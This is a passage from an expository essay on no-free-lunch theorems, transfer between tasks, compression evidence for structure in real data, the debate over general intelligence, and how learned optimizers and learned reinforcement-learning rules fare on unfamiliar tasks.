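With ten billion tasks, about 4.6 million are fair. In a fair task, the second input appears in 2% of examples and has the correct label 50.25% of the time. In a noisy task, it appears in about 0.04% of examples and has the correct label about 50.005% of the time. A learner that uses only the fair tasks has about 930,000 labels for the second input, and on average about 4,600 more of them are correct than incorrect. Chance typically changes this margin by less than 1,000, so the learner picks the wrong label less than once in a million attempts. Pooling all the tasks gives it about 44 million labels for that input. The average margin rises to about 9,300, but the typical chance variation rises to about 6,600, so the learner picks the wrong label about 8% of the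 time. Hanneke and Xu prove that pooling is nearly the best method here for a learner that cannot identify the fair tasks.

A wrong choice in this example lowers target accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, because the second input is rare and its labels are almost random. The theorem is about how quickly small errors disappear as data accumulate, so it does not imply that a learner without relevance information will do badly in absolute terms.

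The result also has limited practical reach because it requires exponentially many tasks. Hanneke and Xu write that nobody can expect to have that many in practice. When there are few tasks compared with the number of examples per task, pooling is nearly the best possible method even without relevance information. They leave open where the difficulty begins between these extremes.

A ranking of the tasks by transfer exponent is enough to remove the difficulty. A learner with ten source tasks and a target task has 2,048 combinations of datasets to choose from, but the ranking reduces these to 11 because the learner only has to decide how far down the list to go. If the least relevant task it includes has exponent *ρ* and the included tasks have *M* examples in total, the guaranteed error is about *M*^(−1/((2−β)ρ)).

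Suppose *β* = 0 and the learner has 100 target examples, a million examples from a source with exponent 2, and 100 million from a source with exponent 8. The target examples alone give an error of about 10%. Adding the first source reduces this to about 3%, but also adding the second raises the error bound to about 32%. The best choice is to leave out the largest dataset, even though all three tasks have the same best classifier.

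Hanneke and Kpotufe's procedure finds the right cut-off without being given the exponents or *β*. It starts with data from the most relevant task and adds the other tasks in order of relevance. At each step, it keeps the rules whose error on the pooled data is not clearly higher than the lowest. It then chooses a rule kept at every step, whose error is close to the best the ranking allows. Small mistakes in the ranking do little harm. Even with no ranking, pooling works well if a fixed share of all examples comes from relevant tasks.

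### A different environment

So far the new task has had something in common with at least some past tasks. If the environment has changed, this may no longer be true. Many theories of learning from several sources express the effect of such a change as a distance. Hanneke and Kpotufe summarise their bounds on the excess error on the new task as

$$(nm)^{-\alpha}+m^{-\alpha}+\text{disc}$$

up to constants, with *α* between ½ and 1. The term "disc" is the distance between the old tasks and the new one. One common version is the largest difference between a rule's excess error on old and new data, over all the rules the learner could choose. With 1,000 examples of each of 1,000 old tasks and *α* = ½, the first two terms add up to about 0.033. If the distance is 0.05, the bound is 0.083, and if it is 0.2, the bound is 0.233. No number of old tasks can bring the bound below the distance.

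This limit is real for some pairs of environments, but for others the distance is too pessimistic. Suppose the new patients' readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the old patients' between 0 and 2, and the true threshold is ½ in both cases. A threshold of 1 gives the wrong answer for half of the new patients but only a quarter of the old ones, so the distance is at least ¼ and the bound on excess error never falls below 25%. But half of the old patients have readings between 0 and 1, and these are as informative as new patients. The transfer exponent is 1, and two old examples are worth about one new example.

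The bound of Du and colleagues accounts for a change in the inputs through *c*. If some combination of blood measurements varies ten times as much among new patients as it did among old ones, as measured by variance, *c* is at most 0.1. The part of the bound for error in learning the shared features is then at least ten times as large. More old examples can make up for this unless *c* is zero, which happens if the new patients vary in a way the old ones never did.

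Data from other tasks can also make a learner perform worse than it would with only the new task's data, an effect called negative transfer. The obvious cause is that the correct answers differ between tasks. If 1,000 old examples give an input one label and ten new examples correctly give it the other, a learner that pools them chooses the wrong label for the new task.

Negative transfer can also occur when the source and target tasks have the same best classifier. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that for any *β* below 1, there is such a pair of tasks for which pooling gives an expected excess error of at least 25% on the target, while the error from using the target data alone shrinks as those data grow. The result requires much more source data than target data. At *β* = ½, with 100 target examples, about 23 million source examples are enough. These contain on the order of 80,000 labels for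 the input that matters, split almost evenly, and one label typically outnumbers the other by around 280 by chance. This surplus is larger than the whole target sample, so the label that pooling picks depends on chance. The same pooled data work well for the source task, where that input is rare and a mistake on it adds little error.

If the environment changes gradually, the order in which tasks arrive can serve as a ranking. Hanneke and Kpotufe apply their procedure to a learner that gets one example at a time from a changing distribution, and treat more recent examples as more relevant. Earlier theories of drift gave an error that never falls to zero if the distribution keeps changing by a fixed amount at each step. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that the error can still fall to zero if the best classifier stays the same and enough past examples have small transfer exponents. This would cover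 a hospital whose mix of patients changes from year to year while the threshold for the disease stays the same, but not a change in the correct answers, such as the move from letters to musical notation.

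## How much structure real-world problems share

All the savings described so far depend on tasks being more regular than the uniform average. Nobody can inspect the distribution that real problems come from, but researchers can measure regularity in any kind of data and have done so for reviews, speech, photographs and tables.

### Almost every possible task is noise

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces them in a fixed programming language. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, roughly the length of the record itself. For a learning task, the data are the correct labels, and the program may read the inputs. In the nine-cell grid, for example, the rule "yes if the middle cell is black" is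 very short but determines all 512 labels.

Few tasks have such short rules. Every program is a string of 0s and 1s, so fewer than 2⁴¹³ programs have 412 bits or less. Each program produces at most one of the 2⁵¹² labelings, so fewer than one labeling in 10²⁹ has a program at least 100 bits shorter than the 512-bit list of labels. Almost all the tasks in the uniform average therefore have no description much shorter than a list of their answers.

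Schaffer's conservation law still holds, but the loss it requires can be tiny. No real learner labels every unseen image correctly on every task that a program of at most 300 bits can label, but one that did would score 50 percentage points above chance on each, the largest gain possible. There are fewer than 2³⁰¹ such tasks, so the law requires the learner to score on average only about 10⁻⁶² percentage points below chance on all the others.

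### Weighting tasks by simplicity

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed giving simpler data more weight. If the shortest program that outputs a string has *K* bits, the string gets a weight of roughly 2⁻ᴷ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a task whose shortest program is 30 bits longer gets about a billionth as much.

Lattimore and Hutter use this weighting to prove that some learner beats guessing. The proof depends on the case where all the training labels are 1, in which their learner predicts 1 for the few remaining inputs. In all other cases it does no worse than guessing on average. The task in which every label is 1 has a short program however many inputs there are, so its weight stays above a fixed level. Any other task that fits the training labels has an exception among the remaining inputs, and its program must specify where. That takes more bits as the number of inputs grows,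 so the weights of these tasks shrink towards zero, and predicting 1 eventually has an expected error below one half.

Their stronger theorem concerns a learner that always picks the simplest labeling consistent with its training data. Each input enters the training set at random with probability *θ*. The learner's labeling agrees with the correct one on every training input, so wherever the two differ, the input must be unseen. Someone who had both labelings could use these differences to describe the random choice of training inputs more briefly, saving log₂(1/(1−θ)) bits for each error. But a random choice has almost no shorter description. The two labelings together take at most about 2*K* bits, where *K* is the complexity of the correct one, so

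$$\text{errors}\times\log_2\frac{1}{1-\theta}\;\le\;2K+\text{constants}$$

For example, let the inputs be the roughly one million strings of 20 binary digits, and let the learner see the labels of a random tenth of them. If the correct rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and the constants add another 1,000, the learner makes at most about 20,000 errors on about 940,000 unseen inputs, or 2%. If the rule takes 50,000 bits, the bound is 70%, which is worse than guessing.

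No computer can carry out this method exactly, because no program can always find the shortest description of its data. Lattimore and Hutter suggest using ordinary compression software as an approximation.

### Compressing real data

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used compression to test whether real data look like draws from the uniform distribution. A compressed file and the program that unpacks it together describe the data, so their combined size is an upper limit on the data's complexity. The team used the standard program bzip2 to compress a collection of Amazon product reviews to 393.2 megabytes and LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, to 8.36 gigabytes. If the reviews were uniformly random, the probability of compressing them this much would be below 10^(−1,292,913,987), and the corresponding bound for speech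 is even smaller.

Almost any file would pass this test, because text files use more bits per letter than they need, so even meaningless text compresses. A comparison with shuffled data is more informative. When Goldblum and colleagues shuffled the two datasets at random, the reviews compressed only to 836.7 megabytes and the speech to 9.69 gigabytes. After compression, the real reviews take up 47% as much space as the shuffled ones, and the real speech 86%.

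A learner also needs regularity in the labels, which Goldblum and colleagues measured by using trained neural networks as compressors. If a network gives the correct label a high probability, that label can be stored in fewer bits than usual. The full description consists of the network's weights, about 2.5 kilobytes of code and the encoded labels. They applied this method to tabular datasets, after removing examples until all labels were equally common, and to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 possible labels. For both photograph collections and most of the tabular datasets, the description was much shorter than a plain list of the labels.

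The same reasoning gives another no-free-lunch theorem. Since random labels almost never have a short description, a classifier can predict them much better than chance only if it takes nearly as many bits to describe as the labels do. For example, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe will almost certainly compress a million random yes-or-no labels by no more than about 1%.

### Networks outside their intended domain

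Reviews and recordings could each be regular in their own way, and then every kind of data would need its own learner. To test whether one bias suits several kinds of data, Goldblum and colleagues turned each table row into an image, with one pixel for each column, and trained a small convolutional network to predict the labels. Engineers designed such networks for photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, but neighbouring pixels made from a table of advertising clicks or airline delays have no such connection.

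The networks still performed well. Goldblum and colleagues explain this with a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − *δ* for a network that has a compressed length of *K* bits and *n* training examples:

$$\text{error on new data}\;\le\;\text{error on training data}+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With a million examples, a network of 10,000 bits and *δ* = 0.05, the last term is about 6 percentage points. The formula contains nothing specific to images or tables, and in the experiments it accounted for most of the networks' performance. However, a network that works on tables may still do worse than a method designed for them. In a 2022 paper that Goldblum and colleagues cite, Grinsztajn and colleagues investigate why tree-based methods still do better than deep learning on tables.

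They also tested language models on number sequences generated from formulas that combine the number 2 and the position *i* by addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that produces it, up to 7. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to more complex sequences, much as Solomonoff's weighting does. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, favoured simple sequences more strongly than much smaller versions did.

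GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of human text, so its preference could come from that training or from its design. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also tested three sizes of GPT-2, an earlier model, both trained and with random initial weights. Each version generated 100,000 sequences of 100 binary digits. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. Random sequences averaged 98.36, and the untrained models averaged 98.00, 97.99 and 98.00. The trained models averaged 60.81, 48.41 and 46.34, with the lowest figure for the largest model.

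The difference between untrained models and pure chance is statistically certain but is less than 0.4%. One completely repetitive sequence in about 270 would be enough to explain it. At that rate, such sequences would still be far more common than under the uniform distribution, and untrained models also strongly favoured repetitive sequences of ten digits. But most of the preference for simplicity in this test came from training on real text.

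If simple answers are usually right, one learner should be able to handle both small and large datasets by using complicated answers only when simple ones fit the data poorly. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by combining a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a larger one, either ViT or Swin, and penalizing the combined model for relying on the larger network. The table gives its accuracy on the two CIFAR collections, with 50,000 training photographs each, and on ImageNet, with more than a million.

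| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Swin | 74.7% | 64.2% | 83.6% |
| GoogLeNet and ViT | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |
| GoogLeNet and Swin | 93.8% | 75.4% | 83.2% |

Each combination comes within half a point of the better network except on CIFAR-100, where the combination with ViT is about 3 points worse than GoogLeNet alone. This supports the argument for a single learner, but only for photographs and with networks that people had already designed for them.

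Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that their observations may not hold for all datasets, since no mathematical proof can establish how real data are distributed. Their sample is also likely to favour regular problems, because people collect and publish datasets for problems they expect a learner to solve.

### What a preference for simplicity assumes

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in discussions of which biases to build into a model. Wolpert holds that the theorems show why any choice of weighting needs an argument. The compression results provide an empirical argument. They show that past data were compressible, but applying this to future tasks assumes that the future will resemble the past, an assumption Hume questioned.

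Sterkenburg and Grünwald's analysis makes this assumption less demanding. The error bound for compressed networks, like their defence of cross-validation, is a relative guarantee. It holds whenever the training and future examples are drawn at random from the same source, even if the world is not simple. If no short network fits the data, the bound is still true but too large to be useful. A user who prefers short descriptions is therefore betting that one will fit, and can check this against the training data.

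Solomonoff's method eventually predicts any sequence that a program can generate, but by Belot's counting argument it fails on uncountably many others. By Putnam's argument, no method that a computer can run eventually predicts even all the sequences that programs generate.

Low Kolmogorov complexity is also not enough to make a task learnable in practice, because a real system may be unable to find or run the short program that solves it. An encryption program with a 256-bit key can generate billions of digits that have tiny Kolmogorov complexity, yet no known practical test can distinguish them from coin tosses. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers do a bounded amount of computation for each input, so they cannot carry out many simple algorithms that would generalise well.

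Simplicity also depends on the programming language. A program written in one language will run in another if we add a translator, and the translator's length does not depend on the data, so the choice of language matters little for large datasets. Lattimore and Hutter expect the effect to disappear above about 1,000 inputs for "natural" languages, but calling a language natural is a judgement about which regularities to expect. For example, one can design a language in which the one-bit program "1" prints a particular random list of 512 labels, which makes that list as simple as possible in that language. Similarly, in a language that has Goodman's "grue" but not "green" as a basic word, describing ordinary emeralds requires a date.

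### The dispute about general intelligence

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, used the theorem in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a rapid cycle in which a machine slightly better than humans at designing machines builds a still better one, and so on. Chollet argued that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", because no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He held that all known intelligent systems are specialised, an octopus in being an octopus and a human in being human.

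The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that the theorem is a trivial statement about random problems and that citing it to draw conclusions about the limits of AI is "not a promising sign". Boaz Barak, also a computer scientist, agreed with parts of the essay but not with its conclusion in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He objected that science makes tools that speed up science, an argument that doesn't involve the theorem.

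Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the most detailed answer in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He compares several ways of predicting coin tosses. One always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, gives heads a probability of

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

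after *M* heads and *N* tails. This is the same kind of counting that gave the task 0011 two chances out of seventeen. After a few hundred tosses, Laplace's rule does almost as well as the fixed prediction on the 73% coin, and it also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A human can also notice that heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, and Solomonoff's method would find any pattern with a short program. Yudkowsky concludes that some methods are more general than others in the kind of world we live in.

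He adds that this generality does little harm even in a random world, and a calculation confirms this for Laplace's rule. Encoding 1,000 coin tosses by always predicting 50% takes 1,000 bits, whatever the coin. Using the predictions of Laplace's rule takes about 1,004 bits on average for a fair coin and about 846 for a coin with 73% heads. The rule is slightly worse than the constant prediction when averaged over all sequences, but much better if biased coins are common.

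Yudkowsky also answers the octopus example by pointing out that humans can function on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it, because past observations predict future ones there as they do on Earth. He agrees that a learner needs some experience of a new environment, but the theorem gives no reason to think it needs much. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human players of Go after three days of playing against itself, and sees no strong reason why a general system could not do the same with scientific reasoning. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the example provides little evidence about problems that have neither.

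The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a broader argument in July 2017 and later updated it in The Intrinsic Perspective as *superintelligence is a free lunch*. He accepts that the theorems ignore how likely each problem is, so he relies on a "No Free Lunch principle", by which adapting a system to some problems handicaps it on others. His example is an organism that is hardier than a tardigrade, multiplies faster than bacteria and hunts better than a pack of orcas, which we can define but could not build. Similarly, he argues that no single brain or network can play perfect Go, bluff at poker, factor huge numbers and plan world domination all at once. As evidence he cites research by Julian Togelius in which no AI player did well across a whole range of computer games.

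One reader replied that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems despite trade-offs, and that the point at which every improvement makes something else worse may lie far above human ability. The reader added that software can change its structure to suit the problem, for instance by writing a chess program to play chess. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* similarly argues that the constraints on evolved brains do not limit artificial systems.

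Hoel answered that his essay in The Intrinsic Perspective is about superintelligence in the sense of a nearly omniscient machine, and does not rule out superhuman ability. In his update, he acknowledges that single systems now do well on many tasks and says he expects to see human-equivalent AI in his lifetime. With these concessions, his principle no longer excludes a system that is better than humans at most things.

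A similar dispute broke out in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that humans only seem general to themselves. He gave chess as an example, since people lack the memory to search through many possible moves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. He argued that brains and large AI models are still general because they are approximately Turing machines, so with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything computable. He added that humans invented chess, although their brains evolved for hunting and gathering.

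Hassabis's distinction is sound, but his appeal to Turing machines shows less than it seems to. A learner that can represent every computable answer still needs a bias to choose between answers that fit the same data, and being able to represent them all does not determine how many examples it needs. Chess is likewise weak evidence for LeCun's view, because a player who is far from perfect at it may still be able to learn thousands of other games.

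LeCun repeated his view in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation about the future of AI published in *Daedalus*. He says that completely general intelligence can never exist, because the theorems imply that any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. He connects this with complexity, since any measure of complexity will classify almost everything as random. However, he also says he has no doubt that machines will eventually match humans in all domains, including science. He therefore objects to the word "general" but does not think the theorems keep machines at or below the human level.

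Chollet has also changed how he treats the theorem. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he notes that it averages over a uniform distribution of problems, which practically relevant tasks do not follow. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a given range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge and experience, so generality is a matter of degree.

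### What the theorem supports

The theorem supports the claim that no universal learner exists, if "universal" means better than chance on average over all possible tasks. Few people in this dispute deny that.

Counting the possible tasks supports the claim that humans are specialised, but only in a sense that applies to every physical system, including octopuses and all future machines. There are 2^(2^1000) yes-or-no tasks for images with 1,000 black or white cells, and 2^1000 is about 10^301. A memory with one bit for each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could distinguish at most 2^(10^80) of these tasks, a vanishingly small share. The count doesn't show whether human abilities are narrow compared with the problems that actually arise.

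The theorem does not show that systems far more general than humans are impossible. One learner can beat another on every task with a short description and still have the same average, because tiny losses spread over the noise tasks are enough to cancel its gains. Equal averages would rule out a general advantage on real problems only if those problems were spread evenly over all possible tasks, and the compression results are strong evidence that they are not. Hoel's trade-offs depend on limited memory, time and energy, and an engineer can give a machine more of each. As Yudkowsky points out, anyone who argues against superhuman generality also has to explain why the same argument does not rule out humans being far more capable than chimpanzees.

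*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* dismisses the no-free-lunch theorems as uninteresting, because nobody needs a system that does well in every environment. But it raises the possibility that generalising across most environments is very hard. The theorems do not bear on that possibility, because they average over tasks that almost never occur. Real data have shared structure, but a learner might find only the part that its training tasks use, like the learner that never saw a thyroid disease.

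## How well learned learning methods work on unfamiliar tasks

The learner that had never seen a thyroid disease could not tell that one of its features was missing. Researchers can find such failures by training an outer loop on one set of tasks and testing the result on tasks that differ in size, length or kind. Many of these tests involve programs that train neural networks.

### Optimizers that are themselves networks

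At each step of a neural network's training, the computer measures the network's loss, a number that falls as its answers improve, on a batch of examples. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The simplest optimizer is gradient descent. Adam, a standard hand-designed optimizer, also uses running averages of past gradients to set the size of each change.

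A learned optimizer replaces this rule with a small neural network. Let *φ_t* be the weights of the network in training after *t* steps, *g_t* the gradient, and *U* the learned rule, which has weights *θ* of its own. Then

$$\phi_{t+1}=\phi_t-U(g_t;\theta)$$

A task *τ* consists of training a particular network on particular data, and the inner loop does this for *N* steps. The outer loop looks for the *θ* that gives the lowest final loss ℓ_N on average over its environment *Q*:

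$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim Q}\left[\ell_N(\phi_N;\theta,\tau)\right]$$

In Baxter's terms, *θ* is the shared part and *φ* is the task-specific part. The aim here is mainly to save training steps rather than examples.

In the largest attempt, Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google (*VeLO*, 2022) trained an optimizer for about four weeks on up to 4,000 of the company's AI chips (TPUs). Their outer loop shifted *θ* slightly in a random direction and in the opposite one, trained networks with both versions, and moved *θ* towards the version that gave the lower final loss. It drew tasks at random from many kinds of network, including image classifiers, small language models and other learned optimizers. It also altered tasks, for example by lowering the precision of the arithmetic.

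VeLO was first tested on 83 small tasks that resembled its training tasks. It trained a network on each task for 10,000 steps. On every task, Adam needed more steps to reach the same loss, even with the best of 15 step sizes. It needed more than 40,000 on about half of the tasks and more than 160,000 on 14%. VeLO also beat NAdamW, a variant of Adam with more adjustable settings, on over 85% of the tasks, even though VeLO had one run per task and NAdamW had 1,000 with different settings.

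VeLO also did well on some kinds of network that were not in its training tasks. For example, on networks that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs, it beat the optimizers with tuned step sizes and roughly matched the heavily tuned NAdamW.

Network size was a greater obstacle. VeLO matched or beat a heavily tuned Adam on medium-sized image networks but fell behind on networks with about 300 million and 650 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion weights, training was unstable, and VeLO did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer that used only a quarter as much data per step. Metz and colleagues put VeLO's limit at about 500 million weights. Only a few of the tasks it was trained on involved networks with even 25 million weights, 5% of that limit.

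Long training runs caused a similar problem. The outer loop trained VeLO on runs of up to 20,000 steps, then did some further training on runs of up to 200,000. On a network that predicts the energy of crystals, VeLO did far better than the tuned hand-designed optimizer up to about 150,000 steps. From 200,000 steps on, it did worse than that optimizer and worse than it had done in shorter runs.

Continuing a finished run with VeLO was also difficult. VeLO receives the planned number of steps at the start and often reduces the loss sharply just before the end. Every network in its training tasks started from random weights, so VeLO was never trained to improve an already trained network. Metz and colleagues compared several ways of extending a run on 620 tasks, and continuing without any changes gave the highest final loss in 52% of them.

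VeLO's training tasks included no reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. When Metz and colleagues used it to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, the robot earned much less reward than with Adam. With another training method, it learned only to stand still.

### An independent test of VeLO

Metz and colleagues also tested VeLO on six larger tasks from a benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium. It matched or beat the best of 20 Adam runs on all but one, a network that predicts molecular properties. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, later compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers, at their default settings, on four MLCommons tasks. The table gives the training loss after a fixed number of steps, where lower is better.

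| Task | VeLO | Best hand-designed optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on advertisements | 0.1229 | 0.1220 |
| Reconstructing medical scans | 0.2804 | 0.2692 |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 0.1046 | 0.0470 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.0153 | 0.0165 |

VeLO had the lowest training loss only on the molecules, the task on which it had lost to Adam in Google's test. Adam had 20 trials with different settings in that test, while Rezk and colleagues did not tune Adam at all, so the result of such a comparison depends partly on how much effort goes into tuning the competing optimizer. The right-hand column also shows the best of five optimizers for each task, and a user could not know in advance which one that would be. Performance on new data matters too, and the network that VeLO trained on photographs had the lowest loss on new photographs.

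Rezk and colleagues also questioned the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. The planned number of steps acts as a setting to tune, because a shorter plan makes VeLO lower the loss faster but may produce a worse final network. With the plan set to 75% of the benchmark's time limit, VeLO reached the target training loss on the advertising task but not on the molecule task. With the plan set to the full limit, the results were reversed.

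They attribute the difference from Google's results partly to the 83 original test tasks being closer to VeLO's training tasks. Someone who has run the outer loop already has good networks for the training tasks, so only new tasks can make up for the compute it used. If VeLO halved the compute needed for jobs that would otherwise take one TPU-month, it would have to be used for 8,000 such jobs to recover the 4,000 TPU-months used to train it.

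### From four tiny tasks to a billion weights

Later versions do better on large networks after training on far fewer tasks. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained an optimizer in 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. Its four tasks were to train very small networks to classify images of handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and house numbers, each shrunk to eight by eight pixels. No training run had more than 2,000 steps.

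Celo2 then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times as large as the networks in its training tasks. It reached a lower loss than VeLO or AdamW, a common variant of Adam. It also trained an image network on photographs for 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as any run it had learned from, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps VeLO took. It matched AdamW at training programs to play Atari video games, where VeLO stopped improving early.

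The comparison with VeLO was not entirely even, because the team tried seven step sizes for Celo2 and kept the best, while VeLO chooses its own. That difference is also part of the explanation for Celo2's success. VeLO learns both the direction and the size of each update, and it learns how the size should change during the run. Celo2 learns only the direction. If *u_t* is the output of its small network for a block of weights, the basic version applies

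$$\phi_{t+1}=\phi_t-\eta_t\,\frac{u_t}{\mathrm{rms}(u_t)}$$

Here rms(*u_t*) is the root mean square of the numbers in *u_t*, a measure of their typical size, and *η_t* is the step size, which the user sets. Dividing by rms(*u_t*) prevents the update size a rule learned on tiny networks from carrying over to large ones. The full version also uses a step from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer, to make the changes to different parts of a block of weights more independent.

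Moudgil and colleagues changed one ingredient of the basic version at a time and measured the loss of a 30-million-weight language model on text outside its training data.

| Version of the learned optimizer | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 3.812 |
| No random rescaling of the training tasks | 4.417 |
| No division by the typical size | 3.961 |
| Learns the size of updates as well as the direction | 3.900 |
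| Half as many units in each layer | 4.128 |
| Twice as many units in each layer | 3.857 |

The random rescaling makes the most difference. It multiplies the weights of the tiny networks by random factors during the optimizer's training, so the four tasks produce gradients of many different sizes. Without it, the language model's loss is 0.605 higher, which means the probability it gives the correct next piece of text is lower by a factor of about 1.8 on average (e^0.605 ≈ 1.8).

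The table also illustrates Baxter's point about the size of a family of biases. An optimizer with more units, or with control over the size of its updates, can represent more rules, including some that work better on the training tasks. But both kinds did worse on the language model than the more restricted standard version, and an optimizer with too few units did worst.

The training tasks contained no text, but Moudgil and colleagues compared the designs on a language model before choosing one. The success with larger language models is therefore not a test on a completely unfamiliar kind of task. This objection applies less to the tests on photographs and Atari games.

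Celo2 also performed almost the same as Muon itself. On a language model with 124 million weights, its best version reached a loss of 3.35588, against 3.35636 for Muon, a difference of about 0.05% in the average probability of the correct text. The two optimizers in this comparison differ only in the rule that supplies the input to Muon's extra step, so learning that rule gave only a tiny advantage.

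Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, kept the same four tasks but changed how the outer loop uses them. An optimizer's errors accumulate over a run, so problems tend to appear late. If every practice run starts from random weights, most of the training goes to early steps that the optimizer already handles well. Their outer loop therefore saves the state at which the loss was lowest and starts 80% of later runs from a saved state.

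Starting from such difficult points made training unstable, so they added a teacher, a hand-designed optimizer. At first the teacher makes all the changes to the weights, and the learned optimizer is trained to imitate it. The learned optimizer gradually takes over the updates, until only the loss on the task guides its training. Muon was the best teacher for Celo2's design, and Adam was the best for an older one.

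The method, called ELO, takes less than seven hours on a single graphics processor. The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer for images) classified correctly after 50,000 training steps.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, hand-designed | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Older learned design | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Older learned design with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
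| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

All four learned optimizers in the table were trained on the same four kinds of tiny task, yet their accuracy on ViT-B/16 ranges from 32% to 76%. The design of the outer loop and the update rule can therefore matter a great deal even when the training tasks are the same.

The advantage over hand-designed optimizers still depended on model size. On language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, Celo2 with ELO reached a lower loss than both AdamW and Muon. With 1.3 billion weights, Muon was best, although ELO improved Celo2 considerably. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalise less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They believe training on larger tasks would help, but they lacked the computing power to try it.

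Learned optimizers may adapt more easily to longer training runs than to larger models. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes an optimizer that was trained on only 160 steps of each run and then used to train a language model for 100,000 steps, 625 times as many. It also worked on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and beat Adam on an image transformer. But the language models in these experiments were tiny, so the results provide little evidence about runs that are both longer and on larger models.

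### Learned rules for trial and reward

A reinforcement learning agent tries actions, receives rewards and changes its behaviour according to an update rule. In DQN, a well-known hand-designed rule, the agent learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. Researchers can also use an outer loop to find the rule. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues trained a rule only on toy problems, and agents that used it reached what the paper calls "non-trivial performance" on Atari games.

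The same line of work at Google DeepMind led to DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025. Its learning rule is a neural network that takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for what the agent should do and predict next. The outer loop adjusts this network so that the agents it trains earn more reward. To test the rule, researchers freeze the network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

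Disco57, one version of the rule, was discovered using 57 Atari games. Notes on the *Nature* paper *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) give its average Atari score as 13.86, where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The average leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. Disco57 outscored earlier rules designed by people, but on the kind of game used to discover it. It also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three sets of games it had not been trained on. Disco103, discovered using a more varied set of 103 games, was stronger still. According to Google DeepMind's *disco rl* page, automated methods may lead the design of such algorithms in future because they scale well with data and computing power.

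Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, tested the released Disco103 under very different conditions. He is an independent researcher with a small budget, and his agents had small networks and saw a game as a short list of numbers instead of images. Each agent made 4 million moves, whereas agents in DeepMind's training ran for 20 to 200 million steps. He compared Disco103 with DQN and with his own rule, also called GREMLIN, which he trained only on artificial games.

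Random neural networks define the rules of these artificial games. Each game's state is a list of 32 numbers, and one network determines how it changes when the player chooses one of four actions. Half of the reward depends on whether the player matches the choice of a second random network, and half on the score a third network gives the new state. Gaspard kept games in which a relative of DQN could beat simple patterns, such as always choosing the same action. He used 16 of them to train GREMLIN.

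GREMLIN had a higher average score than Disco103 on nine of these 16 games. If the two rules were equally good and each game were a coin toss, GREMLIN would win at least nine about 40% of the time. So Disco103, which was learned from human-designed games, did roughly as well on artificial games as GREMLIN, which was trained on them, although GREMLIN's training was far shorter.

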